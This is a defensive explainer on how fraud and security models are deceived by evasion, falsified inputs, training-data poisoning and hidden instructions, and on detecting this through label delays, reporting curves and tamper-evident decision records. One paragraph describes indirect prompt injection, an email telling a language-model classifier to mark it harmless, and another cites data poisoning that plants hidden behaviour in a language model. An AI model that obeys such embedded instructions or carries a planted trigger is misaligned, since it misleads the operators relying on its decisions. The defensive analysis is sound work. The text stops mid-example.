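# Detecting when an AI security or fraud model has been deceived

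## How a security model is deceived and why no alarm sounds

Banks, email providers, employers and government offices use machine-learning models to decide which payments, messages, files, logins and identity checks to trust. These models learn their rules from past cases and apply them to new ones, so anyone who wants a harmful item to pass has a reason to tamper with the data a model learns from or sees. Deceiving a model here means deliberately making it decide wrongly by controlling that data. The term does not imply that the model has a mind. A deceived model carries out its calculation as usual, so the people who run it cannot detect the deception by watching for a malfunction and have to find it another way.

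### From a payment to a decision

A hypothetical card issuer is a bank that gives customers payment cards and bears much of the loss when a thief uses one. When someone pays with a card, the issuer's system turns the payment into features, which are measured properties such as the amount, the shop's country, the time since the last purchase and whether the customer has used the device before. The model combines these features into a numerical score for how suspicious the payment is. The system blocks the payment if the score is above a threshold and approves it otherwise. The issuer chooses the threshold, and a lower one stops more fraud but also blocks more legitimate payments.

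Training determines how the model combines features. An algorithm works through past payments with recorded outcomes and adjusts the model until the fraudulent ones tend to score high. The recorded true outcome of a decision is its label, for example "fraud" after the issuer upholds a customer's complaint. Labels are used to train the next version of the model, and they are the only direct measure of how well the current version performs. They arrive late, often by weeks.

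A missed attack, or false negative, is a harmful item that the model approves. A wrong block, or false positive, is a harmless item that it rejects. Sound models make both errors every day. The invented issuer scores 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its model blocks 10,000 payments, of which 4,000 are frauds and 6,000 are wrong blocks. The other 1,000 frauds get through and, at $200 each, cost the issuer $200,000 a month.

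Models also become less accurate without being attacked, because of drift. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and true outcomes. For example, customers travel in summer, or a new payment app changes what a normal purchase looks like, and a model trained on last year's payments starts to misjudge this year's. The symptoms of drift can look exactly like those of an attack.

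### Four routes to a wrong decision

The usual reference for attacks on learned models is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal: putting the system out of use, extracting private information from it, or making it produce outputs that suit the attacker. Deception belongs to the last category, called an integrity violation.

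In evasion, the attacker shapes the harmful item itself so that an otherwise sound model gives it a low score. A card thief can evade the issuer's model by making the sort of purchase the cardholder usually makes. Much of the research on evasion concerns mathematically optimised changes, often too small for a person to notice, but criminals seem to manage with simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that collect people's passwords. The attackers in that study had used simple image edits without optimising them.

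A corrupted feed is false data entering between the world and the model. For example, a bank asks a new customer to look into a phone camera, but the software receives a video file instead of the live picture. The face model may then judge the picture correctly, since it shows the right face. Vassilev and colleagues have no separate class for this and count face-recognition cases as evasion. One of their cases is ID.me, a company that verified identities for several US state workforce agencies. In the second half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks and claim pandemic unemployment benefits, by people who wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic footage of a real person) or presented images and videos of somebody else. That mixture is a good reason to separate corrupted feeds from evasion. A mask in front of a working camera is evasion, because the camera accurately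 records what is in front of it. When a file replaces the camera picture, the defence has to start with the camera and its connection. The 80,000 also include only the attempts that the company noticed. Successful attacks can be expensive. MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, cites losses of over $77 million from one attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition.

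Poisoning happens earlier, in the data used to train or retrain the model. For example, a criminal group could use its own card accounts to make an unusual kind of payment that nobody disputes. The issuer would record these payments as genuine, and the next version of the model may give similar ones lower fraud scores. False labels have the same effect. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, warns that incorrect feedback can manipulate a model, and a customer's false fraud complaint is one example. According to Vassilev and colleagues, standard performance measures usually reveal poisoning that degrades a model overall, but targeted poisoning, which changes the result for only a few chosen items, is very hard to defend against. It may also require little tampered data. A joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute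 and Anthropic, summarised in ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, found that 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a large language model, whatever the model's size. That number does not apply to a card-payment model, which trains on different data in a different way.

Some organisations now use large language models, programs that read and write ordinary text, to judge emails, insurance claims or support requests. An attacker can add an instruction to an email telling the model to class it as harmless, and the model may follow it. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. It works because such models "combine the data and instruction channels", so the model receives the operator's instructions and the email as one stream of text. A model that accepts only amounts, dates and country codes does not have this weakness.

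Official terminology differs slightly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes fewer distinctions, and its *Machine learning principles* list prompt injection as a form of evasion. A newer NCSC paper has seven classes, including "model input manipulation" and "training data poisoning", according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

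Each route can end in the same wrong approval as an honest error, and none of them requires a break-in to the defender's software:

| Route | What the attacker controls | An honest error with the same result | How it gets in without a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The harmful item | A thief happens to buy what the cardholder usually buys | As an ordinary payment, file or message |
| Corrupted feed | The data on its way to the model | A faulty camera sends an old picture | Through the attacker's own phone or computer |
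| Poisoning | Training examples or their labels | A clerk records a fraud as genuine | Through ordinary accounts and complaints |
| Hidden instructions | Text that a language model reads | The model misreads a clumsy but innocent email | Inside an ordinary email or document |

Deception differs from honest error in intent, which the model's score does not reveal. It is easier to distinguish deception from a break-in. An intruder who steals an administrator's password and raises the issuer's threshold has changed something on the issuer's machines, and the security team can look for the login and the altered setting. A thief who evades the model uses only the access that every customer has. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from their taxonomy both design flaws that cause failures without an adversary and conventional attacks on the platform that hosts the model. In practice, a break-in can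 also deceive the model. If someone breaks into the training database and edits the labels, the investigation needs specialists in both kinds of attack.

### Why no alarm sounds

A deceived model still runs normally, so it doesn't produce the crashes, timeouts or error logs that broken software tends to leave. It accepts any input in the proper format and returns a number. If a fraudulent payment has the features of a weekly grocery shop, the model gives it a low fraud score, perhaps 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody who sees the stored score has a reason to investigate.

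The model's confidence doesn't warn of deception either. A score far below the threshold shows only that the features closely resemble those of past genuine payments. The model doesn't check whether the features are true or whether somebody chose them for their effect on the score. The NCSC therefore asks designers to work out how they would notice a jump in the error rate, and adds that "you can't rely on the ML model to do this itself".

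A second model can look for deceptive inputs, but attackers can evade that model too. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner found ways around ten such detection methods, and that later work showed detection is as hard as building a model that resists the attack. These results come largely from research on images, against attackers who study the defence closely, so they may overstate the difficulty for a card issuer. They still give little reason to trust a detector to catch every deceptive input.

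People don't reliably catch the frauds the model misses either, because those frauds prompt fewer complaints than wrongly blocked payments. An honest customer whose payment is blocked will phone the bank, but a cardholder may learn of a theft the model approved only from a statement. Staff rarely review approved payments. The issuer has 990,000 of them in an ordinary month, and a clerk who checked 1,000 at random would expect to find only one fraud.

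Review teams also tend to examine the cases that the model flags. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a phishing detector that sent security analysts the pages it had marked as uncertain. Among 4,600 of these pages, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector. The alterations had only partly worked, since the detector was still uncertain about the pages. Analysts would not have received an altered page that the detector confidently classified as harmless, so the sample is little help in estimating how many such pages there were.

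A successful deception can look small from inside, as the issuer's figures show. Suppose attackers get 1,000 more frauds a month past the model and everything else stays the same. Missed frauds double from 1,000 to 2,000, the loss also doubles, and blocks fall from 10,000 to 9,000. The table compares that month with an ordinary one and with a month in which criminals made fewer attempts and the model still caught 80% of them.

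| | Ordinary month | Deceived month | Month with less fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments scored | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,750 |
| Payments blocked | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Frauds caught | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Missed attacks | 1,000 | 2,000 | 750 |
| Genuine share of approved payments | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
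| Loss at $200 per miss | $200,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |

At the end of the month, the issuer knows how many payments it scored and how many it blocked. Both counts are the same whether the model was deceived or there was less fraud. Investigating every blocked payment would not show which had happened, because in both cases 3,000 were frauds and 6,000 were legitimate payments. The two months differ only in how much fraud is among the 991,000 approved payments, which few people check. A manager who saw only the block count might reasonably report that fraud was down.

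Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is an even worse guide. It falls only from 99.3% in the ordinary month to 99.2% in the deceived one. A program that approved every payment would score 99.5%, higher than the working model in either month. The share of frauds caught is a much better guide because it drops from 80% to 60%, but nobody can calculate it without knowing about the frauds the model missed.

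### Three separate questions

People who suspect deception often confuse three questions that need different evidence: whether a particular decision was wrong, whether the model is wrong more often than before, and whether someone caused it.

Checking whether a single decision was correct requires only the label for that decision. If a cardholder disputes a payment and the issuer upholds the complaint, the approval was wrong. But one wrong approval is almost no evidence of a problem with the model, which misses 1,000 frauds in a normal month.

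To establish that the model has got worse, the issuer needs many labels and an earlier error rate to compare them with. Even when every label is in, this comparison can miss a small deception. If misses occur independently, a monthly total that averages 1,000 will typically vary by about 32 in either direction (the square root of 1,000) by chance. A doubling would be obvious, but 20 additional misses, which a careful attacker might find quite profitable, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

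The error rate can also rise without an attack. The NCSC says a spike may come from an attack, from inputs unlike anything in the training data, or from drift. Defence planners face the same ambiguity. In *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study of attacks on military AI, the research institute RAND Europe reports that normal malfunctions are hard to tell from deliberate attacks, and it expects this to create openings for miscalculation and mistrust. The study's argument is based on five scenarios, so it shows how such confusion could arise but does not include an estimate of how often it does.

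A card issuer soon has to work out whether drift or poisoning is the cause, because the repair depends on it. The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent payments. If the model has been poisoned, those payments contain the false examples, and retraining on them would build the fault into the next version.

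## How long a wrong decision stays hidden

Before the issuer can ask whether drift or an attack is to blame, it has to find out that its model is missing more fraud than it used to. The labels that would show this arrive slowly. The label delay is the time between a decision and the arrival of its label. The blind period is the time when the model is making decisions but too few labels have arrived to judge them. Some labels arrive within days, so the blind period can end long before the last label arrives.

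### From the payment to the repair

Labeling a missed fraud usually starts with a report from the victim. Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number on 3 March and the model approves the payment. The dates in the table are invented.

| Step | Date | Days since the payment | What makes it slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief takes the goods | 3 March | 0 | Nothing in this case, though an intruder in a computer network may wait for weeks |
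| The cardholder notices | 6 April | 34 | Small amounts, monthly statements, a card the holder rarely uses |
| The cardholder reports the payment | 8 April | 36 | Phone queues, or doubt about whether a relative made the payment |
| An investigator confirms the fraud | 29 April | 57 | A backlog of cases, or evidence that has to come from a shop abroad |
| The issuer stores the label | 30 April | 58 | Separate databases for complaints and for the model |
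| The rise in missed frauds shows in a report | 12 May | 70 | Monthly reporting, or an average that hides a rise in one group |
| Staff add a rule or change the model | 19 May | 77 | Disagreement about the cause, testing, approval |

Of this 77-day delay, 41 days come after the customer phones, so the issuer can shorten that part without customers' help. For example, it could count complaints on the day they arrive and correct the count later, when investigators reject some of them. The first 36 days depend mostly on the cardholder. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues explain in *Credit Card Fraud Detection* that the timing of disputes varies a lot because people have different habits when checking their statements. The paperwork that follows a dispute can also add a substantial delay.

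Malicious files have no cardholder to report them, so their labels come from analysis, which may start with running the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, report that more files arrive each day than the sandboxes can handle, which creates long queues. Human analysts are even scarcer. A file that the model approved with high confidence may not be sent to a sandbox or an analyst until something else draws attention to it.

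### What the published delays measure

Labels for card fraud often arrive one to six months after the payment, according to *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues). The researchers work for Mastercard, but they take this range from earlier research. They attribute the delay to investigations, customer disputes and chargeback periods. In a chargeback, which has its own deadlines, the card issuer reclaims a disputed payment from the shop's bank. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give one month as an example of a typical wait. *Mind the Gap* (Sarig, Guy and colleagues, 2025) reports that labels at Meta, where the harm is a customer who doesn't pay or a payment that is later reversed, typically take several weeks or even months.

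An issuer can't simply adopt one of these figures. *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks* (Dhama, 2026), another Mastercard paper, treats the delay as varying by issuer, payment type and country. For example, a cross-border dispute can take much longer than a domestic one.

Statistics are better for break-ins, because Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes the median dwell time each year for the intrusions it investigates. Dwell time is the number of days an attacker is present before someone detects them (Infosecurity Magazine, *High-Tech Sector Overtakes Finance as Top Target for Cyber-Attacks, Mandiant Reports*, 2026). Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had taken IT jobs under false pretences.

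The time also depended on who noticed the intruder. Organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, while those told by an outsider took a median of 25, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). The intrusions that staff overlook may be harder to find, so better internal monitoring would not necessarily have closed the 16-day gap. Still, a card issuer that relies on complaints is also waiting for an outsider to notice the problem.

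The longest figure comes from fraud by employees. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and 43% of the cases came to light through a tip. Frauds detected through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months, compared with 24 months for those the victim learned about from the police.

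| Published delay | When the clock starts | When it stops | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to six months (Sethi and colleagues) | A payment | The label arrives | Card frauds that somebody reports |
| Median of 14 days (Kutscher) | An intruder gets in | Someone detects the intruder | Break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025 |
| Median of 12 months (ACFE) | An employee's fraud begins | Someone detects the fraud | Employee frauds that ACFE members investigated |

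None of these figures measures how long a deceived model goes unnoticed. A thief who evades a card model never enters the issuer's network, so that attack has no dwell time, and an employee who forges invoices may not have to get past a model. All three figures also exclude undiscovered cases, which probably makes the delays look shorter than they are.

Kutscher describes malware in the Mandiant data that stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered the intruder, they had lost the record of how it got in. An issuer whose labels can take six months to arrive has the same problem if it deletes its payment data after three months.

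### Two deceptions with dates

A criminal group in Shanghai deceived a government-run identity check to issue false tax invoices. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, the group bought high-definition photographs on an online black market and used them with manipulated personal information to get past the face recognition. The scheme reportedly began in 2018 and reached the press in 2021. The deception may have stayed hidden for less than those three years or so, since they include the investigation.

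The false invoices were worth $76.2 million. MITRE's catalogue lists a loss of over $77 million for what appears to be the same case, but the tax lost on a false invoice is normally only part of its value.

Such a scheme could last because the identity check would have recorded each successful deception as a matching face, so its records would have looked normal. The people in the photographs received no monthly statement that might have alerted them. The invoices were a more promising place to look, because a tax official can check whether anyone delivered the goods.

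Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* traces the theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, to June 2026. That month, an engineer who worked on the company's wallets, the accounts that hold cryptocurrency, installed a tampered copy of a common developer tool. The security team caught this, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

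In September the attackers approached another engineer with a fake job offer. For the interview, he downloaded a coding assignment containing malware onto his work computer. Binance's endpoint protection, which monitors staff computers for malicious programs, did not detect it. The malware disguised its code and replaced part of a legitimate developer tool with a malicious version, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. If the protection relied on a learned model, as many such products partly do, this was evasion.

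On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two more engineers. Nine days later, at 20:05 UTC on 29 October, cryptocurrency began to leave Binance's wallets. According to IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026), an internal alert about large transfers set off the investigation. *Binance* (2026), in the Greek business outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that more than $1 billion had already gone when the security team spotted the breach. Outside firms that monitor public cryptocurrency records also noticed the unusual activity. The total passed $6 billion within about half an hour, and the last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first.

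The September malware had therefore been in place for at least 29 days before the theft, and for up to 58 if it ran at the start of the month. Staff eventually noticed the movement of money, which they could see however the endpoint software had classified the program. A card issuer's nearest equivalent is a count of customer complaints, which also doesn't depend on the model's scores.

Binance called the program "0-day malware", a term that suggests nobody could have known about it. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, rejected the term and said that employees had simply run malware that the protection missed. Reviewers of a missed attack can expect similar disagreements, since a company has a reason to describe its own miss as unavoidable.

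### Missing and false labels

Many frauds never get a correct label, however long the issuer waits. Dhama illustrates this with a hypothetical card network that processes 1 million payments a month, of which 10,000 are fraudulent.

| What happens | Frauds lost at this step | Frauds left |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals attempt 10,000 frauds | 0 | 10,000 |
| Issuers decline some of the payments | 4,000 | 6,000 |
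| Nobody reports some of the approved frauds | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Some reports arrive too late for the next training run | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Some of the labels are wrong | 200 | 2,300 |

Someone who counted only the 2,300 correct labels would conclude that fraud was less than a quarter as common as it is. Those frauds would also be an unrepresentative sample, because they come disproportionately from diligent issuers and from cases that customers notice quickly.

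A declined payment has no outcome, because no money moves and nobody has anything to dispute. The issuer can ask the cardholder whether the attempt was genuine, but it never sees what would have happened had it approved the payment. This can leave a large share of payments without outcomes. Sethi and colleagues tested their method on data from one large issuer whose risk systems declined about half of all payments.

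According to Dhama, frauds can go unreported because the cardholder never notices, the amount is below a reporting threshold, or the issuer lacks the staff to file a report and absorbs the loss. If a third of approved frauds go unreported, as in the example, an issuer that eventually receives 1,000 reports has approved 1,500 frauds.

Reports can also be false. A cardholder may forget a purchase and dispute it, which labels a genuine payment as fraud. A clerk may also record a real fraud as an ordinary disagreement with a shop. Dhama's method leaves out customers who dispute payments they made themselves, because their complaints are part of the fraud and follow a different pattern.

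Investigators label payments much sooner than customers do, but they label a different set of payments. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators can check only a few alerts a day. They start with the highest-scoring payments, phone the cardholders and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. The other payments stay unlabelled at first. If nobody disputes one within a set time, the system records it as genuine.

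Fast feedback of this kind is good for finding wrong alerts, but it rarely covers the payments that deceived the model. However, when investigators confirm a fraud, they usually check all the recent payments on that card, so one obvious fraud can expose earlier ones that the model approved.

Suppose the invented issuer labels undisputed payments as genuine by default after 30 days, when only 60% of its customers' fraud reports have arrived. Its records then list as genuine 400 of the 1,000 frauds it misses in an ordinary month, and 800 of those it misses in the deceived month. A model that the issuer trains before the late reports arrive will learn from those false labels.

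Dhama proposes reconstructing the missing labels statistically. The issuer estimates the chance that it approves a payment, the chance that someone then reports a label for it, and the chance that the label has arrived by now. Multiplying the three gives *q*, the chance of seeing a label. In the example with 10,000 frauds, *q* is 0.6 × 0.667 × 0.625, or 0.25. If every fraud had this same chance, each fraud label would represent four frauds, so 2,500 labels would give an estimate of 10,000 frauds.

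Real payments have different chances, so the method combines this weighting with a prediction. Let *m* be the predicted probability that a payment is fraudulent, and let *y* be its label, with 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. The corrected value is:

- *m* + (*y* − *m*) / *q*, if a label has arrived
- *m*, if no label has arrived

Suppose *m* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.25. A fraud label then gives the payment a corrected value of 0.02 + 0.98 / 0.25, or 3.94. The average of these values over many payments estimates the true fraud rate, although a single value can't be read as a probability. A further step adjusts for wrong labels. Dhama proves that, with enough data, the average is correct if the issuer gets either the chance or the prediction right at each stage.

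The proof assumes that the recorded features account for whether a label appears. Attackers can break this assumption by choosing victims who are unlikely to complain, for reasons that the issuer's data don't capture. The method also has few real outcomes to use above the blocking threshold. If the issuer declines every payment there, *q* is zero, so the formula can't divide by it and only the prediction is left. A let-through sample, in which a small random share of these payments goes ahead, would supply some real outcomes.

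### Estimating the total from early reports

An issuer can estimate how many frauds it missed without waiting for every complaint. A reporting curve shows what share of reports normally arrives within a given time after a transaction, and the issuer can use that share to scale up the number of reports it already has. Insurers use much the same method to estimate the cost of accidents that nobody has reported yet.

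To draw the curve, the issuer takes payments old enough for all their reports to be in and works out how many of those reports had arrived by day 7, day 30 and so on. For the invented issuer, the figures are 30% by day 7, 60% by day 30, 90% by day 90 and 100% by day 120. It then calculates:

estimated missed frauds = reports so far ÷ share that normally arrives by this age

| Age of the payments | Share of reports normally in | Reports, ordinary month | Reports, deceived month |
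|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 300 | 600 |
| 30 days | 60% | 600 | 1,200 |
| 90 days | 90% | 900 | 1,800 |
| 120 days | 100% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Payments from the month when the model was deceived produce 600 fraud reports within seven days of being made. Dividing by 0.30 gives an estimate of 2,000 missed frauds, about 16 weeks before the count is complete. If frauds and reports occur independently, chance typically shifts that estimate by about 80 either way, which is small compared with a rise of 1,000.

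The issuer measures age separately for each payment, so it doesn't have to wait for the month to end. In an ordinary month, it misses about 33 frauds a day, and 10 of them are reported within a week. Under the deception, each day's payments produce 20 such reports. A single day's count is too noisy to rely on, but a week of payments would produce 140 reports instead of the expected 70, and chance typically shifts that total by about eight. The issuer can have the full count two weeks after the deception began, when the last of those payments is seven days old. This timetable works only if the issuer counts complaints as they arrive, without waiting for an investigator to confirm them.

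A rise in early reports can also mean that customers are reporting fraud sooner. Suppose the issuer adds a button for reporting fraud to its app, and 60% of reports now arrive in the first week. The usual 1,000 missed frauds will then produce 600 reports by day 7, the same number as the deception did. The issuer can tell the two apart by continuing to track reports on the same payments. If missed frauds have doubled, it should have about 1,200 reports by day 30. If customers are only reporting faster, the total will level off at around 1,000.

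A more dangerous error occurs when the attacker picks victims who report late. Dhama warns that attackers can concentrate on the payments whose labels arrive slowest. Suppose the 1,000 additional frauds all fall on customers who rarely check their accounts, and only 5% of them report within a week. The issuer then receives 350 reports by day 7 and estimates 1,167 missed frauds, a rise of 17% when the true rise is 100%. The issuer may have a more accurate estimate by day 120, but the attacker has had four months to continue the fraud.

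Separate curves for different kinds of customer and payment would help, as long as the issuer can identify the slow groups. But small groups have few past frauds, so their curves are unreliable. Dhama handles a similar problem, with small issuers in a card network, by pulling each issuer's estimated chances towards the average. Doing the same with the curves would make them steadier, but it could also hide a small group's slow reporting. The group's early reports would then look more complete than they are, and the issuer would underestimate the loss.

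A reporting curve can't count frauds that nobody ever reports. The invented issuer eventually hears about all the frauds it missed, which is an optimistic assumption. A real issuer could use the curve only to estimate how many frauds will eventually be reported. To find out how many never will be, it would need another method, such as investigating a random sample of approved payments.

### What each day of delay costs

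The deception costs the issuer an additional $200,000 a month, or about $6,700 a day. The additional loss is $100,000 if the issuer stops it after 15 days and $800,000 if it stops it after 120. The 77 days in the invented timeline would cost about $513,000. An issuer that waited for complete labels for a whole calendar month would lose $1 million, because payments from the last day of the month don't reach 120 days until day 150.

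Stopping the deception on day 15 instead of day 120 therefore saves $700,000. If the issuer expects one such deception every two years, faster detection is worth up to $350,000 a year, minus the cost of investigating false alarms.

Among the employee frauds in the ACFE survey, those that lasted longer also had larger losses. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months, $100,000 for those caught in seven to twelve months, and $1.115 million for the 5% that lasted more than five years.

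A fixed cost per day of delay would be misleading for an attack like the one on Binance. The malware sat on an engineer's computer for weeks before any money left the wallets, so finding it on 28 October could have prevented the whole theft. Once the transfers began, the loss grew by billions of dollars within minutes. A fast response still mattered then, because stolen money is easier to stop before the thieves move it. Tether, Circle and other partners helped Binance freeze close to $3 billion within the first day.

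## Recording each decision so that it can be checked later

By the time a customer's complaint exposes a fraud, the information that led the model to approve the payment may have changed or disappeared. The label for the stolen-card payment of 3 March reached the issuer's database 58 days later. To find out why the model approved that payment, the issuer needs a decision record, which is a stored account of one decision with enough detail to repeat it. The issuer can't reliably assemble this record afterwards, so the system has to write one for every payment as it decides, including the 990,000 it approves each month.

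### What the record holds

The table shows a complete record for the 3 March payment, with invented values. The last column gives the question each field helps answer later.

| Field | Value for this payment | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | March payment 83,501; 3 March, 14:07:32 UTC | Was this decision made in the affected period? |
| Raw input | The payment message as it arrived, in separate storage; hash 9c41…e07b | Did the false data arrive with the payment or enter afterwards? |
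| Feature values | Amount $200; shop in the cardholder's country; 26 hours since the last purchase; device used before: no; confirmed frauds from this device: 0 | What numbers went into the model? |
| Data sources | Card network; customer history as of 14:07; device database, release 32 | Which other decisions relied on the same faulty source? |
| Model version | Version 14; file hash 51d8…a2c6; training run 88 | Which model produced the score, and from what training data? |
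| Score | 0.35 | How close was the payment to being blocked? |
| Threshold version | 0.80; setting 9, in force since 12 January | Had someone changed the threshold? |
| Rules applied | Spending limit: passed; list of blocked shops, 2 March edition: no match | Did a fixed rule decide the case instead of the model? |
| Action | Approved | Does the action follow from the score and the rules? |
| Human override | None; nobody reviewed the payment | Did a person change the result, and why? |
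| Label, added later | Fraud, stored 30 April; customer's complaint of 8 April, upheld by an investigator on 29 April | Was the decision wrong, and how good is the evidence? |

The raw input is the payment message before the system turns it into features. Some organisations keep only its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the message, which changes if anyone alters the message. A hash takes up little space, but nobody can rebuild the message from it. It can only confirm that a copy from elsewhere, such as the shop's bank, matches the message the issuer received, which is rarely enough to investigate a corrupted feed. To check whether a face came from a live camera, an investigator needs the video, and preferably details of the phone and software that captured it.

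Staff can use the training run recorded in the model field to trace the data used to train the model. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each run and each dataset a unique identifier so that staff can reconstruct how a model was built. This is harder when the model comes from an outside supplier. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for US banks, warns that suppliers may not hand over the code, data or method. An issuer can still store what it sent to the model and the score it received, and it can ask for a contract term that requires the supplier to keep old versions.

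When a person overrides the model, the record should contain more than a yes or no. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on the logging of human–AI work, argues that recording inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people share in the decision, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, similarly treats a named reviewer with the authority to decide as evidence of supervision, but not an organisation chart. If a clerk at the issuer releases a blocked payment, the record should include the clerk's name, the reason and the information on the screen at the time. It should also distinguish a payment that a clerk examined and left alone from one that nobody examined.

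Staff should record where each label came from as well as its date. Under the invented issuer's 30-day rule, "genuine" can mean that an investigator phoned the cardholder or only that nobody complained. This difference also matters when the issuer retrains its model. Staff should add each label as a new entry that refers to the original decision, and never overwrite an earlier entry. Then, if an investigator changes "genuine" to "fraud" in April, the record will still show the label the issuer had in March.

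### Repeating a decision exactly

It may seem wasteful to store the feature values when the issuer already has the payment message and the customer's history. In principle, its software could calculate the features again whenever an investigator needed them. But many features describe the state of a database at one moment, and that state changes. In the example, the payment itself changes two of them:

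| | Stored on 3 March | Recalculated on 10 March | Recalculated on 19 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device used before | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmed frauds from this device | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score from model version 14 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.91 |

When the score is recalculated a week after the payment, the thief's device counts as one the customer has used before, so the payment looks safer than it did. By 19 May the issuer has confirmed the fraud and linked it to the device, which raises the recalculated score to 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80. An investigator who relied on the May score would wrongly conclude that the model had flagged the payment at the time, and would look for whoever or whatever had then let it through.

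The May error also makes a model look better than it is. If the issuer tested version 14 on recalculated features, the test would include information from the complaints, and the model would appear to catch frauds it had missed.

A database that keeps the history of each value can reduce the problem if it stores both when an event happened and when the issuer learned of it. Suppose the same device had been used for another fraud on 1 March, which the victim reported on 20 March. A query for frauds before 3 March would count that fraud, although the issuer could not have known about it when approving the payment. Even with both dates, the result may be wrong if programmers have since corrected the code that calculates the feature.

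With a stored record, an investigator can repeat the decision in four steps:

1. Load model version 14 and check that the hash of its file matches the one in the record.
2. Enter the stored feature values and compare the new score with the stored 0.35.
3. Apply the stored threshold and rules, and compare the result with the recorded action.
4. Calculate the features that depend only on the payment message from the raw input, and compare them with the stored values.

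A different score in the second step points to a changed record, the wrong model file or different software. If the score matches but the action doesn't, the fault lies in the threshold, the rules or an unrecorded override. The fourth step can expose an error or an intruder's tampering in the software that prepares the features. If everything matches, the system worked as intended on the data it received. The investigator then has to ask whether that data was false, someone had poisoned the model, or this was an ordinary miss.

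To recompute a score later, the issuer has to keep old model files and the software that runs them. A different processor or a newer software library may change the last few decimal places, so the comparison with the recorded score should allow for a tiny difference. That difference could change the action for a payment that scored 0.7999999 if the threshold is 0.8, but it has no effect on the action for most payments.

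### Exposing altered entries

A decision record is poor evidence if anyone could have edited it. A clerk who released a payment for an accomplice might want to lower the stored fraud score, and an intruder might want to remove the traces of a break-in. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

The simplest kind is a hash chain. The software calculates each new entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it impractical to find two inputs with the same result. The result is usually written as 64 characters. A much weaker rule is enough to show how the chain works: the software multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits.

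Suppose four entries each contain only a payment score, in hundredths, and the chain starts from 100. The clerk later changes the second payment's score from 0.91 to 0.19 to make the payment look like an ordinary approval.

| Entry | Original score | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 100 × 7 + 35 = 735 | 735 | 735 |
| 2 | 91 | 735 × 7 + 91 = 5,236 | 236 | 164 |
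| 3 | 6 | 236 × 7 + 6 = 1,658 | 658 | 154 |
| 4 | 48 | 658 × 7 + 48 = 4,654 | 654 | 126 |

If the clerk changes only the score, anyone who recalculates the second hash gets 164, while the log still contains 236. A more careful clerk would replace the later hashes too. The altered chain would then be consistent, and nobody could find the change from the log alone. But its last hash would be 126, which wouldn't match the original 654 if the issuer had already sent that number to an outside auditor. The chain is therefore of little use against someone who controls the whole log, unless a copy of the latest hash is kept out of that person's reach.

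Checking a single payment with a chain is slow. To connect an early entry to the final hash, the auditor has to recalculate every hash after it, which could mean reading almost a million payments for one month. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The same toy rule works here, with the left number multiplied by 7 and the right number added:

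1. Hash each entry separately, with 100 as the left number. The scores 35, 91, 6 and 48 give 735, 791, 706 and 748.
2. Combine neighbouring hashes. The first pair gives 936 and the second gives 690.
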